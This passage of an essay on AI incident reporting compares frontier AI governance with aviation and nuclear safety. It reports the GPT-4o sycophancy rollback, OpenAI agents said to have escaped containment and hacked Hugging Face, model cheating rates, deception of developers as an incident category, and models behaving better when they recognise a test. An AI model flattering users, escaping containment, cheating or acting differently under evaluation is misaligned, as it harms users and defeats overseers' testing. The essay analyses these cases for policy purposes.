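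The Forum's limited membership is another gap. According to Lawfare, Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, does not belong, and neither does Moonshot or any other Chinese developer. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members. Anthropic already makes some information public by regularly publishing reports on how people have tried to misuse its models (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

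### Four conditions from older industries

Four things helped the schemes in aviation and nuclear power work. The table compares those schemes on these four points with the Forum and with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026.

| Condition | Older example | Frontier Model Forum | California's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed definition of an incident | The FCC's threshold for telephone outages | Categories of information, but no definition of an incident | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" |
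| Protection for those who report | The FAA's waiver for pilots who report mistakes | Confidentiality and limits on use | Reports exempt from public-records requests, with some whistleblower protection |
| Independent investigators | Annex 13 accident investigations | None | A state office reviews reports |
| A regulator behind the scheme | The NRC behind INPO | None | The attorney general can seek penalties |

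California's narrow definition covers four kinds of incident, listed in Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Two of them, stealing or tampering with a model's weights and losing control of a model, count only if someone is hurt or killed. The third is actual harm from a catastrophic risk, which a California Assembly analysis describes as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that increases catastrophic risk.

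This definition soon excluded a serious incident, in which OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under the law. The nuclear industry had the same problem before Three Mile Island. Westinghouse did not tell the American regulator about the stuck valve at Beznau, partly because no rule required it to.

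The European Union's AI Act covers a broader range of incidents. Since August 2025, it has required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which can include serious harm to property or the environment.

The Forum argues against defining reportable incidents too broadly. It says that too many minor reports could hide the important ones, and that companies will share less with one another if sharing triggers a legal duty to report. It thinks near misses should be reported through voluntary channels. Aviation partly supports this, since pilots admitted mistakes more readily to NASA than to the agency that could suspend their licences. But NASA's database is public, whereas the Forum's channel serves six companies. Aviation also has compulsory reporting, as *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out.

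California developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Fifteen days may be too slow to warn others. In 1991 a telephone failure in Los Angeles preceded a similar one around Washington by 16 days, so a report filed on day 15 would have left one day to act on it. The larger problem is that California's law doesn't require the state to warn other developers at all. The text published by CounselStack lets officials pass reports to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Everyone else gets an annual summary, starting in 2027, with the companies' names removed. The law therefore helps the government monitor developers but does little to help them learn from one another.

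Protection for people who report is also incomplete. The law has no equivalent of the FAA's waiver, and an honest report could reveal that a company broke its own published safety rules, which is itself a violation. The law protects whistleblowers at frontier developers (McGuireWoods, 2025), but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025).

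Nobody in frontier AI has the job of an accident investigator. Embedded evaluators can look inside a company, but the company controls their access. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits. California has since passed laws to create independent verification organisations and a register of AI auditors. These organisations and auditors would mostly assess systems and models, which is closer to certification than to finding out why something went wrong.

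The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The Forum has even less power over its members. Lawfare suggests giving it legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight, all of which the American securities industry's self-regulator has. RAND also doubts that voluntary commitments on AI security are enough, because companies face competitive pressure and their approaches vary.

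Other states are copying California with changes. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that New York and Illinois have also passed laws that include incident reporting. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York will require disclosure within 72 hours, but only from January 2027.

Singer and colleagues (2026, *Trust but Verify*) see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before making stricter rules, and think California still needs to ensure it hears enough about serious incidents. OpenAI said in August that the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In November a state report recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s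 nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). These proposals would fill many of the gaps in the table, but they are not yet law.

### Antitrust law and safety agreements

AI companies can tell each other about a jailbreak and still compete as hard as before. But if they agree to delay their models, customers have less to choose from, and American antitrust law restricts such agreements between competitors.

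On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

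The subscribers will need to show that the companies had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers accused the local phone companies split off from AT&T of conspiring to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court threw out the case because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out. AI leaders can likewise each favour a slowdown without having agreed to one.

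Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). Guidance may well be enough for sharing information, because the Forum's members already share it under an agreement that their lawyers designed to comply with antitrust law. But guidance does not stop private customers from suing for three times their losses. In 2014, the two federal antitrust agencies issued reassuring guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress still added an exemption the next year.

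An agreement to slow down is a harder case because its purpose is to limit what the companies do. Aviation largely avoided this problem because the FAA could make CAST's remedies compulsory, so airlines that adopted them were obeying the law instead of an agreement with their competitors. A legal limit on AI development would work the same way.

### One model as one fleet

Copies of a popular AI model are more alike than the aircraft in any fleet. A320s differ in age, repairs and sometimes engines, but a company can run thousands of copies of a model with the same weights, the numbers that training produces. Instructions and settings vary between users, but a flaw in the weights is present in every copy.

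So many people use these models that a rare fault should appear quickly. OpenAI said in April 2025 that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, a fault that affects one conversation in a million would occur about every 20 minutes. In a fleet of 6,000 airliners, a design fault that causes one incident per million flights would take about a month to appear. But the AI fault would also affect 500 people in a week, and somebody would still have to recognise it.

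In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because it flattered users too much. The updated model praised bad ideas and could encourage users' anger or urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

Developers train a model partly by having it produce answers and rewarding the better ones. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on whether users had clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. People tend to like agreeable answers, and the new reward weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Other changes, such as making more use of saved information about a user, may have contributed. Each change had looked helpful when OpenAI considered it alone.

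A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight *w*, the two answers earn

honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*
flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*.

The honest answer wins as long as *w* is below one-third. Above that, training rewards flattery, even though the main reward still prefers honesty.

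The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests before release, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. A trial with a small group of users also went well, but it shared a weakness with the training it was meant to check, because people who enjoy flattery in training data will probably enjoy it in a trial too. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the measurements looked good, and later called that the wrong decision.

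OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted about five days, while Airbus took 29 days from the JetBlue incident to the A320 recall, though it had to find a much less obvious cause. Both companies could act fast because they had an earlier version to go back to.

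### Do different developers' models fail together?

A business that doesn't trust one model's answers can check them with another developer's model. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes, just as an airliner's second engine helps only if it doesn't share the first one's defect.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made similar errors when forecasting the answers to 568 questions. The average correlation between the errors of two models was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between human forecasters. A correlation of 0 would mean that one model's errors did not help predict another's, and 1 would mean that they rose and fell together exactly. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference.

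Correlation limits how much anyone can gain by averaging several models. If *n* forecasts are equally accurate and each pair has an error correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error, as a share of one forecast's, is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*.

| Correlation between errors | Error variance left with three forecasts | With a very large number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.2, typical of people | 47% | 20% |
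| 0.77, as for the three models | 85% | 77% |

Three models with this correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. But some of the correlation comes from the questions, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster will have been wrong in the same direction. The human figures also come from other research, so the gap between people and models may be smaller than it looks.

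*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice questions. When models got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Shared errors are only part of the reason the vote did worse, since weaker models can also outvote a better one.

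On 1.6% of the questions, all 15 models failed. If each model independently got a quarter of its answers wrong, all 15 would fail on about one question in a billion (0.25¹⁵). A few of the shared failures may come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model seem wrong.

Better models may still share defects. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that share a developer or a base architecture. One likely reason is that developers train on much of the same text. Similarly, American reactor vendors had different designs but used the same alloy, Inconel 600, and their reactor heads cracked in the same way.

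These measurements mostly concern knowledge and judgement, and models may differ more in behaviour. In Gray Swan's tests, models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. A second developer's model may therefore protect a business fairly well against one company's training mistake, such as the flattering update, but less well against a misconception that many models learned from the same sources. Even flattery is partly a shared defect. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found it in five assistants from three developers and traced it partly to people's preference for answers that agree with them.

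### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it ran the model on its own computers. A company that releases a model's weights can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it. An airline that ignored an airworthiness directive would be breaking the law, and inspectors could find its aircraft. Copies of a model are much harder to find, and some users may prefer the faulty version, for instance because its safeguards are weaker. California's proposed shutdown power would have the same limit. Developers therefore have to find serious faults before they release the weights, when far fewer people have used the model.

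Many AI faults are also harder to notice than a crash. The flattery was easy to see because it was in the text of every conversation. A model that gives slightly wrong legal advice, or leaves a security hole in a program, may do harm for months before anyone connects the cases. Even then, outsiders would struggle to calculate a rate like aviation's accidents per million flights, because developers don't publish complete records of how people use their models.

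*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about airworthiness standards, and that capabilities change so quickly that what a pre-release audit must assess keeps changing. An aircraft type stays in production for decades, so its makers and regulators have time to learn its weaknesses, whereas developers may replace an AI model within months. They can apply lessons about training and testing to the next model, but they can't transfer a long safety record to it.

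Testing AI models presents a further problem because a model, unlike a turbine disk, can recognise a test and behave differently. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took covert actions less often when their reasoning showed that they had recognised a test than when it did not.

Even a very large set of clean test results is weaker evidence if the model can tell when it is being tested. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure would normally show, at 95% confidence, that the true failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the model recognised 90% of the tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 1,000 would be evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the limit would rise to 3 in 1,000. Testers usually cannot tell which tests the model recognised.
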